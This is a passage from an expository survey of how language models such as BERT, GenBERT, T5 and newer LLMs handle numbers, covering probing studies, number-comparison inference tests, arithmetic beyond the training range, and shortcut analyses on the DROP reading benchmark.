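GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 work through a problem before answering, while GPT-4.1 does not, so the table cannot separate the effect of size from that of intermediate steps. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Roy and colleagues did not train a model on problems from one generator and test it on problems from another. Still, GPT-5's scores show that a general-purpose model from 2025 could solve these problems at greater depths than SimpleLogic's and with meaningless words. It took about 90 hours, compared with about ten minutes for BERT.

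## Numbers outside the training range

An exact rule determines which of two whole numbers is larger. The one with more digits is larger, and if they have the same number of digits, the first digit from the left that differs decides. This rule works for numbers of any size, so a model that learned it from small numbers could apply it to large ones. BERT did not learn it. After training on sentences with numbers from 30 to 49, BERT handled new sentences with numbers in that range much better than the same sentences with numbers from 60 to 79. The way BERT reads numbers is probably part of the cause.

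### How subword tokens split numbers

BERT splits numbers into subword tokens, as it does words. According to *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023), "600" could become "6" and "##00", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) describe how "132" might become "1" and "32", while "232" becomes "23" and "2". These two numbers have no token in common, although both end in 32.

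Even neighbouring numbers can split into tokens differently, because the vocabulary depends on which strings were frequent in ordinary text. If it contains "1400" but not "1399", then 1400 is a single token, while 1399 might become "139" and "##9", where the first token is the same one used for the number 139. A model has to learn that "23" is worth 23 when it stands alone, 230 when one more digit follows and 2,300 when two do. It could learn this with enough examples, but many numbers are rare in text.

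### Reading a number's value from BERT's vectors

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, used probes to measure how much information about a number's size survives in its vector. They had noticed that NAQANet, a question-answering model, did badly when they enlarged the numbers in its passages. They gave BERT one number at a time, kept BERT's parameters fixed, and trained a small network on the resulting vectors to do one of three tasks:

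- **List maximum:** given the vectors of five numbers, pick the position of the largest.
- **Decoding:** given one vector, output the number's value.
- **Addition:** given two vectors, output the sum.

Each probe was trained on a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested on the other 20%. The test numbers were new to the probe but came from the same range as the training numbers. The table gives accuracy on the list-maximum task, where guessing scores 20%. ELMo is an older pre-trained model that reads words character by character, and the character networks are smaller models that also read this way.

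| Source of the vectors | 0 to 99 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| BERT | 95% | 62% | 52% |
| ELMo | 98% | 88% | 76% |
| Character network, untrained | 97% | 87% | 84% |
| Character network, trained with the probe | 97% | 93% | 88% |

The models ranked in much the same order on the other two tasks. For numbers up to 9,999, the root-mean-square decoding error was 2,883 with random vectors, 432 with BERT's, 62 with ELMo's and 12 with the trained character network. BERT's vectors therefore contain a fair amount of information about size, but it is coarse. Wallace and colleagues suspect that subword tokens are the cause, since the models that read single characters did better.

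Some of BERT's decline on the wider ranges comes from the design of the task. Wallace and colleagues made each list by adding random offsets to one number, with a variance of one hundredth of the size of the range. The offsets have a standard deviation of about 1 for numbers up to 99 and about 10 for numbers up to 9,999. The range grows a hundredfold while the gaps grow only tenfold, so in the widest range a probe often has to distinguish numbers that differ only in their last two digits. However, the character networks were tested on the same lists and declined much less.

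The untrained character network has random parameters, but a probe did better with its vectors than with BERT's on all three ranges. Its vectors evidently preserve each digit and its position, and the probe learned to work out the number's value from them. A high score therefore shows that a probe can recover the digits from a vector, but it does not show that the encoder learned the number's value during pre-training. BERT's lower scores mean that the digits are harder to recover from its vectors.

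To test extrapolation, Wallace and colleagues trained the list-maximum probe on numbers from 0 to 150 and tested it on larger ones.

| Source of the vectors | 151 to 160 | 151 to 180 | 151 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35% | 11% | 14% |
| ELMo | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| Character network, untrained | 80% | 47% | 41% |
| Character network, trained with the probe | 81% | 75% | 73% |

On two of the three ranges, the probe scored below the 20% expected from guessing when it used BERT's vectors. It scored between 15% and 22% with random vectors, so the low scores probably mean only that BERT's vectors gave it no useful information.

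Decoding also failed for numbers much larger than those in training. A probe trained on BERT's vectors for numbers between –500 and 500 usually predicted a value near the highest training value. The probe may be the cause, because neural networks generally have trouble producing values larger than any they produced in training. That explanation fits the list-maximum task less well, because the answer there is always one of five positions and the trained character network still scored 73% on the widest range.

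These results have limited bearing on fine-tuned models. BERT learned from running text, so a bare number is an unusual input for it. Its parameters also stayed fixed during probing, so the probes measure what BERT supplies at the start of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might make the digits easier to use.

### "More than" and "less than"

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested a fine-tuned BERT on inferences that depend on comparing two numbers. They took 30 MultiNLI premises that contain a number, asked crowd workers for alternative wordings of the other parts, and let a program combine these into hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. The hypothesis repeats the premise except for the number and the phrase in front of it. One premise is "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years". The label then depends on the phrase and number in the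 hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | With a smaller number | With a larger number |
|---|---|---|
| lasted more than … years | entailment (2) | neutral (9) |
| lasted less than … years | contradiction (5) | neutral (12) |
| lasted … years | contradiction (5) | neutral (8) |

For each wording, the correct label is one of two, depending on the numbers. A model that interpreted the phrases correctly but could not compare numbers would therefore get about half the answers right.

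The smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI alone, scored 84.7% on MultiNLI and 39.8% on these pairs. It was right on 50.3% of the entailed pairs, 55.3% of the contradictions and 1.7% of the neutral pairs. The paper describes the labels as balanced, but the average of those three figures is only 35.8%. The overall score matches the proportions in which the program generates hypotheses, which are 4 entailed, 6 neutral and 12 contradictory for each premise:

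$$\frac{4 \times 50.25 + 6 \times 1.69 + 12 \times 55.31}{22} = 39.77$$

If the test had this mix, a program that always answered "contradiction" would have scored 54.5%, well above BERT.

Rozen and colleagues report that BERT almost never predicted "neutral" when two sentences differed only in the number phrase. BERT may have learned this from MultiNLI, where neutral hypotheses tend to add a detail, because the hypotheses in these pairs don't add one.

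### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may score badly on a challenge set because its training data had too few similar examples, or because it cannot learn to handle them. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed distinguishing these causes by training the model a little further on a small sample of the challenge set, then testing it again on both the challenge set and the original benchmark.

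If the model now does well on both datasets, they conclude that the original dataset had a gap and that the model can do the task. If neither score changes, they blame the model. A drop on the original benchmark is harder to interpret because it suggests that the two datasets conflict in some way, for instance through an artefact that only one of them has.

They tried this on the NLI stress tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). One test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which lowers its word overlap with the premise without changing the label. After training on 100 examples from this test, ESIM, a pre-BERT model that also failed on HANS, recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy and kept its score on MultiNLI. Further training barely helped on misspelled sentences.

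The numerical stress test has 7,596 pairs made from algebra problems. In one entailed pair, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the hypothesis is that he has "less than 750 pounds". At least two of three annotators judged 98% of a sample trivial for people. But the six models that Naik and colleagues tested, all older than BERT, scored between 21% and 31%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

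ESIM needed only 100 examples to close the whole gap on this test, and the Decomposable Attention model needed 750. Both then did substantially worse on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about numbers from so few examples, and found a simpler explanation in an artefact of how the test was made. The program that generates the test adds "more than" or "less than" to the hypothesis of every entailed pair. It makes neutral pairs by swapping the two sentences of an entailed pair, which moves the phrase to the other sentence. Half the contradictions only change a number and contain neither phrase. Three rules that check which sentence has the phrase, if either does, label 82% of the pairs correctly without comparing any numbers.

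### Splitting the test by number range

Rozen and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on their own examples. The training and test examples used different sentence templates, but both used numbers from 2 to 999. BERT did well after about 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000, though its MultiNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points. Apart from that loss, the problem looks like a gap in MultiNLI that more data can fill.

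They reached a different conclusion after a single change, which was to train BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49 and test it separately on 30 to 49, 60 to 79 and 200 to 299. The sentence templates were the same throughout, with different words filled in. BERT did substantially better on the training range than on the other two, where its accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and had apparently stopped rising. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were very similar to those for 200 to 299. A model that ignores the numbers can get about half the pairs right, so a score below 70% implies little successful comparison.

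The wording mattered far less than the numbers. When BERT was trained on short, simple sentences and tested on long, complex ones, or the reverse, the difference was at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples.

Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which number is larger in specific pairs. This is quite possible in the narrow range, because the 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would contain each pair about 50 times. But memorisation does not explain the near-perfect score on the range from 2 to 999 well, because those numbers form almost a million ordered pairs and 100,000 examples can include only about a tenth of them. BERT may instead have learned roughly how each number ranks among the others. That would let it compare two numbers it had never seen together, but would not help with a number it had never seen at all.

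They conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness in generalising across number ranges, though training on a wide range of numbers largely solved the problem within that range. By contrast, a few hundred training examples with subject and object swapped were enough to improve BERT on other constructions in HANS, apparently because it had already learned the grammar in pre-training. It seems not to have learned an ordering of numbers in pre-training that it could apply in the same way.

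This also limits what inoculation can show. If the new training and test examples come from the same narrow distribution, a model can close the performance gap without learning the general rule.

### EQUATE

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) combines the numerical stress test with four other NLI tests that involve quantities. Three use sentences from news, Reddit headlines and older entailment datasets, and the fourth uses simple arithmetic problems. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, averaged only 1.7 points more than always choosing each test's most common label. It scored 72.8% on the news sentences, where choosing the most common label gives 50.7%. But it scored 36.9% on the stress test, where guessing gives 33%, and 42.2% on the arithmetic problems, where guessing gives 50%.

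For comparison, Ravichander and colleagues wrote a program, Q-REAS, that extracts the quantities from both sentences and compares or combines them using explicit rules. It scored 63.3% on the stress test and 71.5% on the arithmetic problems, but only 61.1% on the news sentences, where wording matters more.

A perturbation test on 218 entailed news pairs changed a number in each hypothesis so that it contradicted the premise. In one pair, the death toll of a crash changed from 79 to 80. The accuracy of OpenAI's first GPT model, the best neural model on EQUATE, fell from 72.0% to 51.2%, while that of Q-REAS rose from 75.4% to 98.1%. The test was easy for Q-REAS, because a program that rejects every hypothesis with a mismatched number would get all of these pairs right. Even so, GPT missed about half of the contradictions when a changed number was the only evidence.

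### Arithmetic beyond the training range

Inference from sentences requires other skills besides comparing numbers. The training range still matters in pure arithmetic, which doesn't require those skills. Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, built GenBERT, a version of BERT that can generate its answers. They split every number into single digits and trained the model on automatically generated sums and short word problems. This training raised its F1 score from 49.3 to 72.3 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic.

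In *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023) tested GenBERT on arithmetic problems with numbers larger than those in its training data. They compared it with an ordinary BERT they had trained on a quarter of GenBERT's arithmetic problems, and with two versions of their own method.

| Model | Up to 20,000 (training range) | 20,000 to 100,000 | Next larger range |
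|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT | 100% | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| BERT trained on arithmetic | 96.6% | 7.2% | 0.12% |
| … with a penalty for distance from the right value | 95.7% | 9.7% | 0.12% |
| … and protection of important parameters | 98.0% | 19.4% | 0.12% |

Training usually treats every wrong token as equally wrong, so an answer of 14,435 is no better than 9 when the correct one is 14,434. The distance penalty makes the error larger the further the answer is from the correct value. The last version also discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for ordinary language. For each parameter $\theta_i$, with its original value $\theta_i^*$ and an estimate $F_i$ of its importance for language, training adds a penalty in proportion to

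$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Sharma and colleagues introduced this term mainly to prevent forgetting. The BERT they trained on arithmetic without it scored 32.7% on MultiNLI, no better than guessing, compared with 83.9% for the original. With the term, the model scored 84.1%. The term also accounts for about 10 points of the improvement on larger numbers, compared with 2.5 for the distance penalty, perhaps because it keeps the model from fitting the training range too closely.

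GenBERT's errors suggest that it had learned part of the procedure for subtraction. For 61,176.23 – 46,741.95, it answered 534.28 instead of 14,434.28. For 97,190.59 – 90,226.03, it answered 7,964.56 instead of 6,964.56. In both answers, the digits near the decimal point are right, but the leading digits are wrong or missing. None of the repairs helped with still larger numbers, where every model was almost always wrong.

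### Changing how numbers are written

GenBERT's failure just outside its training range means that splitting numbers into digits is not enough for extrapolation. It can still make learning much easier. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5, the text-to-text model, on 1,000 addition problems at a time and wrote the numbers in different ways:

| Notation | How it writes 832 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
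| Ordinary | 832 | 0% from five digits upward |
| Separate digits | 8 3 2 | declines to 0% at 15 digits |
| Words | eight hundred thirty-two | 40% to 60% for 5 to 15 digits |
| Digits with their place value | 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | near 100% up to 15 digits |

When the digits are separate, T5 still has to count the digits after an 8 to determine whether it means eighty or eight hundred. Writing the place value beside each digit removes the need to count, and with this notation T5 learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits. Every notation reached at least 97% when there was enough training data, so a good notation mainly reduces the number of examples the model needs.

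No notation let T5 handle numbers longer than those in training, and even a version with 3 billion parameters failed. Nogueira and colleagues thought that neither larger models nor more data would solve this. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues instead gave transformers an explicit signal of each digit's position within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, these models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. The earlier failures therefore do not reflect a general limit of transformers.

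This method is hard to add to an existing model. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the most helpful changes to tokens and architecture must be in place when training starts. Replacing the number representations of a trained model can take about as much compute as pre-training it.

Scientific notation is a simpler change, though it also needs new pre-training. Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, pre-trained a version of BERT called NumBERT on text in which 314.1 appears as the digits 3141, a marker and the exponent 2, so that the exponent gives the order of magnitude directly. They then trained probes to predict which of 12 orders of magnitude best matched an object's typical length, mass or price.

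NumBERT chose the right answer slightly less often than BERT (40% against 42% for length), but its predicted distributions were closer to the real ones by a measure that penalises distant errors more. It was better at judging which of two things is larger (76% against 71%) and no different from BERT on ordinary question answering and NLI. The notation therefore seems to help with rough magnitudes, but these tests did not measure extrapolation.

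Recent language models split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's latest open models and newer versions of Meta's Llama have a token for every number of one to three digits. Splitting 12345 into groups of three from the left gives "123" and "45", so the value of "123" depends on how many digits follow it. Splitting from the right gives "12" and "345", which line up with the thousands and the units. In experiments the paper cites, models did arithmetic better when numbers were split from the right or into single digits.

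A model that reads numbers as single digits must still combine those digits into a value. *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) cites a test in which a version of Google's FLAN with digit tokens did 10% worse when the numbers in the same questions were scaled up to the thousands.

### Numbers in current text-embedding models

Text-embedding models represent a sentence or passage as a single vector. Search systems use them to find the passages whose vectors are most similar to a question's vector. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this similarity reflects the numbers in the text. Each of their 1,000 items has a financial question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", and two answers that differ only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model gets an item right if the correct answer's vector is more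 similar to the question's vector than the wrong answer's is.

The 13 models averaged 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Those built on large language models averaged 56% and the encoders 51%. The models did best on decimals such as 0.8, averaging 62%, with NV-Embed-v2 reaching 74%. On four-digit integers they averaged exactly 50%. Deng and colleagues link this to the tokenizer splitting numbers into several pieces, but spelling the numbers out in words helped only a little.

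Half of the questions ask for a value above a threshold and half for one below it, so a model that always chose the larger number would also score 50%. Accuracy was much higher on the "above" questions, which suggests that some models favor larger numbers. The models also did better when the question was only "Which number is above 200?", without the financial context. Changing one number in a long sentence has little effect on the overall similarity.

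The numbers may be present in the vectors all the same. Deng and colleagues trained a linear probe to read them and concluded that this worked better for encoders than for models built on large language models. Their measure of fit, adjusted $R^2$, does not support that conclusion:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test answers, apparently 300, and $p$ is the length of the vector, which ranges from 384 to 4,096. Since $p$ is larger than $n$, the denominator is negative, so all the published values are above 1, and for vectors of a given length a higher value means a worse fit. Solving for the ordinary $R^2$ gives about 0.6 for RoBERTa and nearly 0.9 for most of the models built on large language models, which is roughly the opposite of what the paper reports. On this reading, the larger models' vectors preserve the numbers fairly well, but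 comparing whole vectors makes little use of them. A language model that reads the retrieved passages would still have access to the digits.

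## Arithmetic questions answered with scrambled wording or the wrong passage

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), a set of about 96,000 crowdsourced questions on short passages, tests whether a model can find the right numbers in a text and calculate with them. People score 96.4 F1. The best model in *DROP* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, scored 47.0, and two years later the record was 90.1. In *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021) gave six published models DROP questions with the words in random order or with an unrelated passage, and the models still answered many of them correctly.

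### Subtraction by choosing signs

In one DROP passage about the art galleries of Taunton, Hughes/Donahue opened in 2007 and Art Euphoric in 2008. One question asks which opened later, and another asks how many years apart they opened. A model that copies spans can answer the first question with "Art Euphoric", but it has to calculate the answer to the second, which is 1. According to *NT5?!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), about 61% of DROP's answers are numbers. A BERT that could only copy spans scored 32.7 F1.

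NAQANet, the model that scored 47.0, has four output layers: one for spans of the passage, one for spans of the question, one for counts from 0 to 9, and one for arithmetic. For arithmetic, a program first lists the numbers $n_1, \dots, n_m$ in the passage. The model gives each number a coefficient $s_i$, and the program works out the sum:

$$\text{answer} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\, n_i, \qquad s_i \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

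In the Taunton passage, the correct coefficients are 0 for the 4, –1 for 2007 and +1 for 2008, which gives 1. Most later DROP models kept this design and used BERT or RoBERTa as the encoder.

A model of this kind can subtract correctly without representing how large the numbers are. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a passage dates Super Bowl XXXI to 1997 and Super Bowl XXXVII to 2003, and the question is how many years separated the games. The model only has to put a plus on the number beside the later game's name and a minus on the number beside the earlier game's. The same signs would be right if the passage had X and Y in place of the years. Counting is similar, since the model just picks one of ten labels.

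The training data contain only the final answer, not the calculation. Geva and colleagues explain that training therefore rewards every way of reaching the answer that the output layers allow. In the Taunton example, a model can get 1 by doing the right subtraction or by picking the count label "1". Passages with many numbers allow more accidental ways to reach the answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model did the intended calculation.

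### Scrambled and shortened questions

Al-Negheimish and colleagues selected 6,848 questions from DROP's validation set: 5,850 with a number as the answer and 998 comparisons, which they recognised by words such as "larger". On this selection, NAQANet scored 45.7 F1 and the five newer models scored between 73.3 and 79.8. Of the newer models, MTMSN and NeRd use the larger BERT, GenBERT uses the smaller one, and TASE and NumNet+ use the larger RoBERTa.

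The researchers scrambled each question in three ways, by shuffling single words, pairs of words or runs of three. One question asks how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. With single words shuffled, it begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population about 1100". The questions average 12 words, but in a separate test the models saw only the first few words of each, such as "How many years did it".

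Al-Negheimish and colleagues break down the results of three models by how many numbers the passage contains. Averaging over their four groups of questions gives these F1 scores:

| Question shown to the model | MTMSN | NeRd | TASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Runs of three words shuffled | 72.8 | 74.3 | 71.7 |
| Pairs of words shuffled | 66.9 | 70.5 | 62.9 |
| Single words shuffled | 50.1 | 61.0 | 34.3 |
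| First five words only | 22.5 | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| First three words only | 11.8 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| First two words only | 5.9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The models' F1 after a full shuffle ranged from about 35 to 61. NeRd kept more than three quarters of its original score, while TASE kept less than half. NAQANet's score hardly changed. Models built on RoBERTa generally lost more than those built on BERT.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues had expected scores close to chance because shuffling can destroy a question's meaning, but often the meaning can still be recovered. Most people who saw the scrambled population question beside its passage could work out its meaning, because it contains "years", "decrease", "population" and both figures, and a decrease must go from the larger figure to the smaller. Word order matters even less in "which opened later, A or B". But it matters in questions like "How many more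 points did Denver score in the first half than Carolina in the second?", where swapping the team names changes the answer. A score on scrambled questions combines results from both kinds of question, and the study has no human score to compare it with.

The breakdown by passage suggests that the models did more than guess on scrambled questions. Twelve numbers form 66 possible pairs to subtract and 24 form 276, so a guessing model should do worse on passages with more numbers. MTMSN did so when given only five words of each question, scoring 30.3 on passages with at most 12 numbers and 16.7 on those with more than 23. On fully scrambled questions, its score fell only from 50.1 to 48.3. It was probably using the scrambled words to find the right numbers, much as a person would, while making little use of how the words fitted together.

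The shortened questions are better evidence of shortcuts, since nobody can work out the full question from "How many years did it". Some of the success comes from common answers. The five most frequent answers are the same in the training and validation sets and cover almost 20% of the data. With two words of the question, NeRd got 17.8% exactly right when the answer was among the ten most common and 4.2% otherwise. With five words the gap was smaller (30.8% against 22.2%), so frequent answers cannot fully explain the success. DROP's passages are also much alike, mostly football reports, census summaries and accounts of historical events, and a model may learn which calculation usually goes with which question opening.

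One might still want a model to flag a scrambled question instead of answering it. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) trained models to do this by adding one scrambled example, labelled "invalid", for every normal one. NAQANet and two sizes of MTMSN trained this way flagged 95% to 100% of scrambled DROP questions. NAQANet wrongly flagged 3.2% of normal questions and MTMSN at most 0.2%, and accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same.

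A model could learn to detect broken grammar and still ignore word order when it works out an answer. Applying the same training to NLI gives some reason to think it does more than teach the model to detect broken grammar. On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, BERT's accuracy on misleading subsequence cases rose from 0.6% to 38.1%, and on constituent cases from 2.7% to 11.5%, although the added data had no examples of either. Both scores are still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

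### Comparison questions with the wrong passage

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also left the questions intact and replaced the passages. They paired each question with a passage drawn at random from the dataset, a dummy passage that read "This is a sentence.", or one fixed passage from the hidden test set. The models scored between 10 and 17 F1, and most of their correct answers were to comparison questions. The table gives the number of comparison questions each model answered correctly with the right passage, and the share of those it still answered correctly with a wrong one. MTMSN could not run on the dummy passage.

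| Model | Correct, of 998 | Random passage | Dummy passage | Fixed passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| TASE | 829 | 63.1% | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.7% | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56.2% | – | 58.2% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.2% | 16.5% | 27.5% |

These percentages need a baseline. Many of the questions offer two options, as in "which group is larger: households or people?" A model that read the passage perfectly, and tossed a coin between the options when the passage was useless, would still keep half of its correct answers. Suppose that the wording alone fixes a share $a$ of a model's correct answers and that it tosses a coin on the rest. It then keeps a share $r$, where

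$$r = a + \frac{1-a}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = 2r - 1$$

With random passages, this gives 12% for MTMSN, 13% for GenBERT, 26% for TASE, 44% for NeRd and 96% for NAQANet. Keeping 56% is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, while NAQANet's answers barely depended on the passage. The estimates are rough and probably somewhat low, because some of the 998 questions offer more than two options, which makes a guess less likely to succeed.

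NumNet+ fell well below one half, so it cannot have been choosing between the two options at random. It may have answered with a number or a piece of the irrelevant passage. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suspect that the cause is its extra module, which connects the passage's numbers in a graph. GenBERT kept many more answers with a random passage than with the dummy one, perhaps because a random DROP passage often resembles the right one.

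A model can keep its answers even when the wording doesn't give them away. For example, a model that always picked the option named first would keep 100% of its correct answers, but would be right only about half the time if the options were in random order. The wording is informative only if the model is also right much more often than that. The wording is clearly informative in the households example, because almost any town has more people than households. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also think models may have learned from a question's structure which of the two options to pick.

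The DROP paper included partial-input tests, the counterpart of hypothesis-only tests in NLI. A model given only the question scored 8.6 F1, and one given only the passage scored 2.3. Although these scores made the dataset look safe, an average over all question types can hide a weakness in one of them. The roughly 620 comparison questions that NAQANet still answered correctly with random passages add only 9 points to an F1 score over 6,848 questions.

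### Two readings of NAQANet's comparisons

Two years earlier, Wallace and colleagues had drawn a much more favourable conclusion about the same model. NAQANet scored 49.2 F1 on the whole validation set but 89.0 on 477 either-or comparisons, such as which of two countries exports more. Its training had not directly taught it the size of numbers, so they took the result as a sign that it had acquired numeracy by learning to answer questions.

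The later experiment suggests a different explanation for the 89.0, which is that most of it could have come from the wording of the questions. The two sets of questions differ because each group of researchers used its own word patterns to select comparisons, but both come from the same validation set. Wallace and colleagues' figures imply about 410 exactly correct answers among the 477. With the fixed passage, NAQANet lost only about 32 of its 635 correct comparison answers. If the 635 include all of the 410, then at least 378 of the 477, or 79%, would have been right without the relevant passage. The overlap may be smaller, and the two studies scored answers slightly differently.

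Their results on superlative questions are harder to explain this way, because the wording of "How many yards was the longest field goal?" does not contain the answer. NAQANet scored 67.7 F1 on 861 such questions. Wallace and colleagues also changed every number in a passage, either by adding the same random whole number to each or by multiplying each by the same random whole number. The longest field goal stays the longest under either change. To keep the official answers valid, they altered only the vectors the model received for the numbers and had it answer by selecting a position in the original text.

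| Change to the passage's numbers | All questions | Superlative questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Add 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 |
| Add 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by 11 or more | 38.8 | 32.0 |

Wallace and colleagues rightly present this drop as a failure to extrapolate, but it also shows that NAQANet had been using the numbers. A model that chose its answer from the surrounding words alone would have scored the same after every change. NAQANet may have learned how familiar numbers rank, or only that a long field goal is usually 50-odd yards, and either rule would fail on a field goal of 600 yards. The superlative questions are therefore better evidence of some numeracy than the either-or questions, even though NAQANet scored lower on them.

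Wallace and colleagues improved NAQANet's performance by training it on altered numbers. They added a second copy of each comparative and superlative example, with the numbers multiplied by up to 10 and then increased by up to 20. This doubled the model's F1 on superlative questions in a test set with still larger numbers.

These results don't carry over directly to BERT, because NAQANet represents words with GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, combined with a small network that processes characters. The BERT and RoBERTa models relied on the passage much more in comparison questions, though NeRd kept 72% of its correct answers without the right passage.

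### Teaching arithmetic with generated examples

Choosing signs for the numbers in a passage limits which questions a model can answer. It can find how many yards a player threw for touchdowns in total, but it cannot identify who threw 45 yards in total, because the program computes the sum only after the network has finished, too late to help pick the name. GenBERT avoids this limit by calculating inside the network. But when Geva and colleagues fine-tuned it on DROP alone, it scored roughly 20 points below earlier models, which suggests that DROP has too few examples to teach arithmetic from scratch.

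They therefore trained it first on examples that a program could generate in any quantity. One set had a million bare calculations, such as "largest(13.42, 115.5, 72.76)". The other had 2.5 million questions about short passages, which the program assembled from 12 sentence templates and a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. In one passage, a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families in Spain and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families there. The program keeps a tally of who has what, from which it calculates that there are 47 more Japanese families than Polish ones.

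| Training before DROP | F1, all questions | F1, number answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 42.3 |
| Calculations | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| Generated passages | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Both | 72.3 | 75.2 |

Training on either set alone produced most of the gain. GenBERT's score on SQuAD, which requires no arithmetic, stayed level with BERT's at 88.6 F1, partly because GenBERT kept predicting hidden words in ordinary text while it learned to calculate. A version trained on the calculations without that task scored 85.8.

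GenBERT's skill transferred only in part when Geva and colleagues tested it, without further training, on addition and subtraction problems from three other collections. It got 22% to 28% right, compared with 1% to 2% for the version trained without the generated examples. MTMSN, which chooses signs, did as well or better. Every model failed completely on calculations with more than three numbers. Of 100 DROP questions that GenBERT got wrong, 43 required something its generated examples did not cover, such as sorting.

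Yang and colleagues repeated the approach with NT5, a version of the smallest T5 model, which has 60 million parameters. They trained it on the same generated examples, then on SQuAD, then on DROP together with a task of classifying each question by type. F1 on DROP's test set rose from 45.9 to 70.8, close to GenBERT's 72.4. Training on everything at once scored 66.5 on the validation set, compared with 70.3 for training in stages. So the gain does not depend on BERT or on GenBERT's design, but neither study tested whether its model relied on the passage more than earlier models did.

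### DROP and large language models

By January 2025, large language models made few mistakes on DROP. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several models 250 DROP questions and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 41 questions as badly written and corrected the answers to 6 others. On the remaining 209, OpenAI's o1 made no errors at high reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made six each. A perfect score on 209 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%.

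Flaws in the benchmark caused 77% of the models' errors on the original 250 questions, which makes DROP scores in the eighties hard to interpret. *Fusion is the New Mutation* (2026) reports 84.0% on validation questions for an automatically designed series of prompts. The series first sorts each question into counting, arithmetic, comparison, span or date, much as NAQANet chose between output layers. If nearly a fifth of the questions are faulty, as in Vendrow and colleagues' sample, many of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark rather than the model.

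Vendrow and colleagues also found that several models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85% of the time. These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and their high average scores again hid a consistent error on one type of question.

### Altered word problems since 2025

Newer perturbation tests mostly use arithmetic word problems, which give the facts and the question in one short text. The problems are often taken from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) takes problems that a model has solved, changes the numbers and recalculates the answers. It cites earlier experiments in which language models often failed on such variants because they made arithmetic errors or used invalid steps.

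*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that have the same answer and differ only in the characters' names or in the way a number is written ("$5" or "5 dollars"). It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but not the variant. Some flips would occur even if the changes did no harm. If a model had a 95% chance of solving each version, independently of the other, it would flip on $0.95 \times 0.05$, or almost 5%, of the pairs. It would solve only the variant equally often, so a fair measure of fragility has to compare the two rates.

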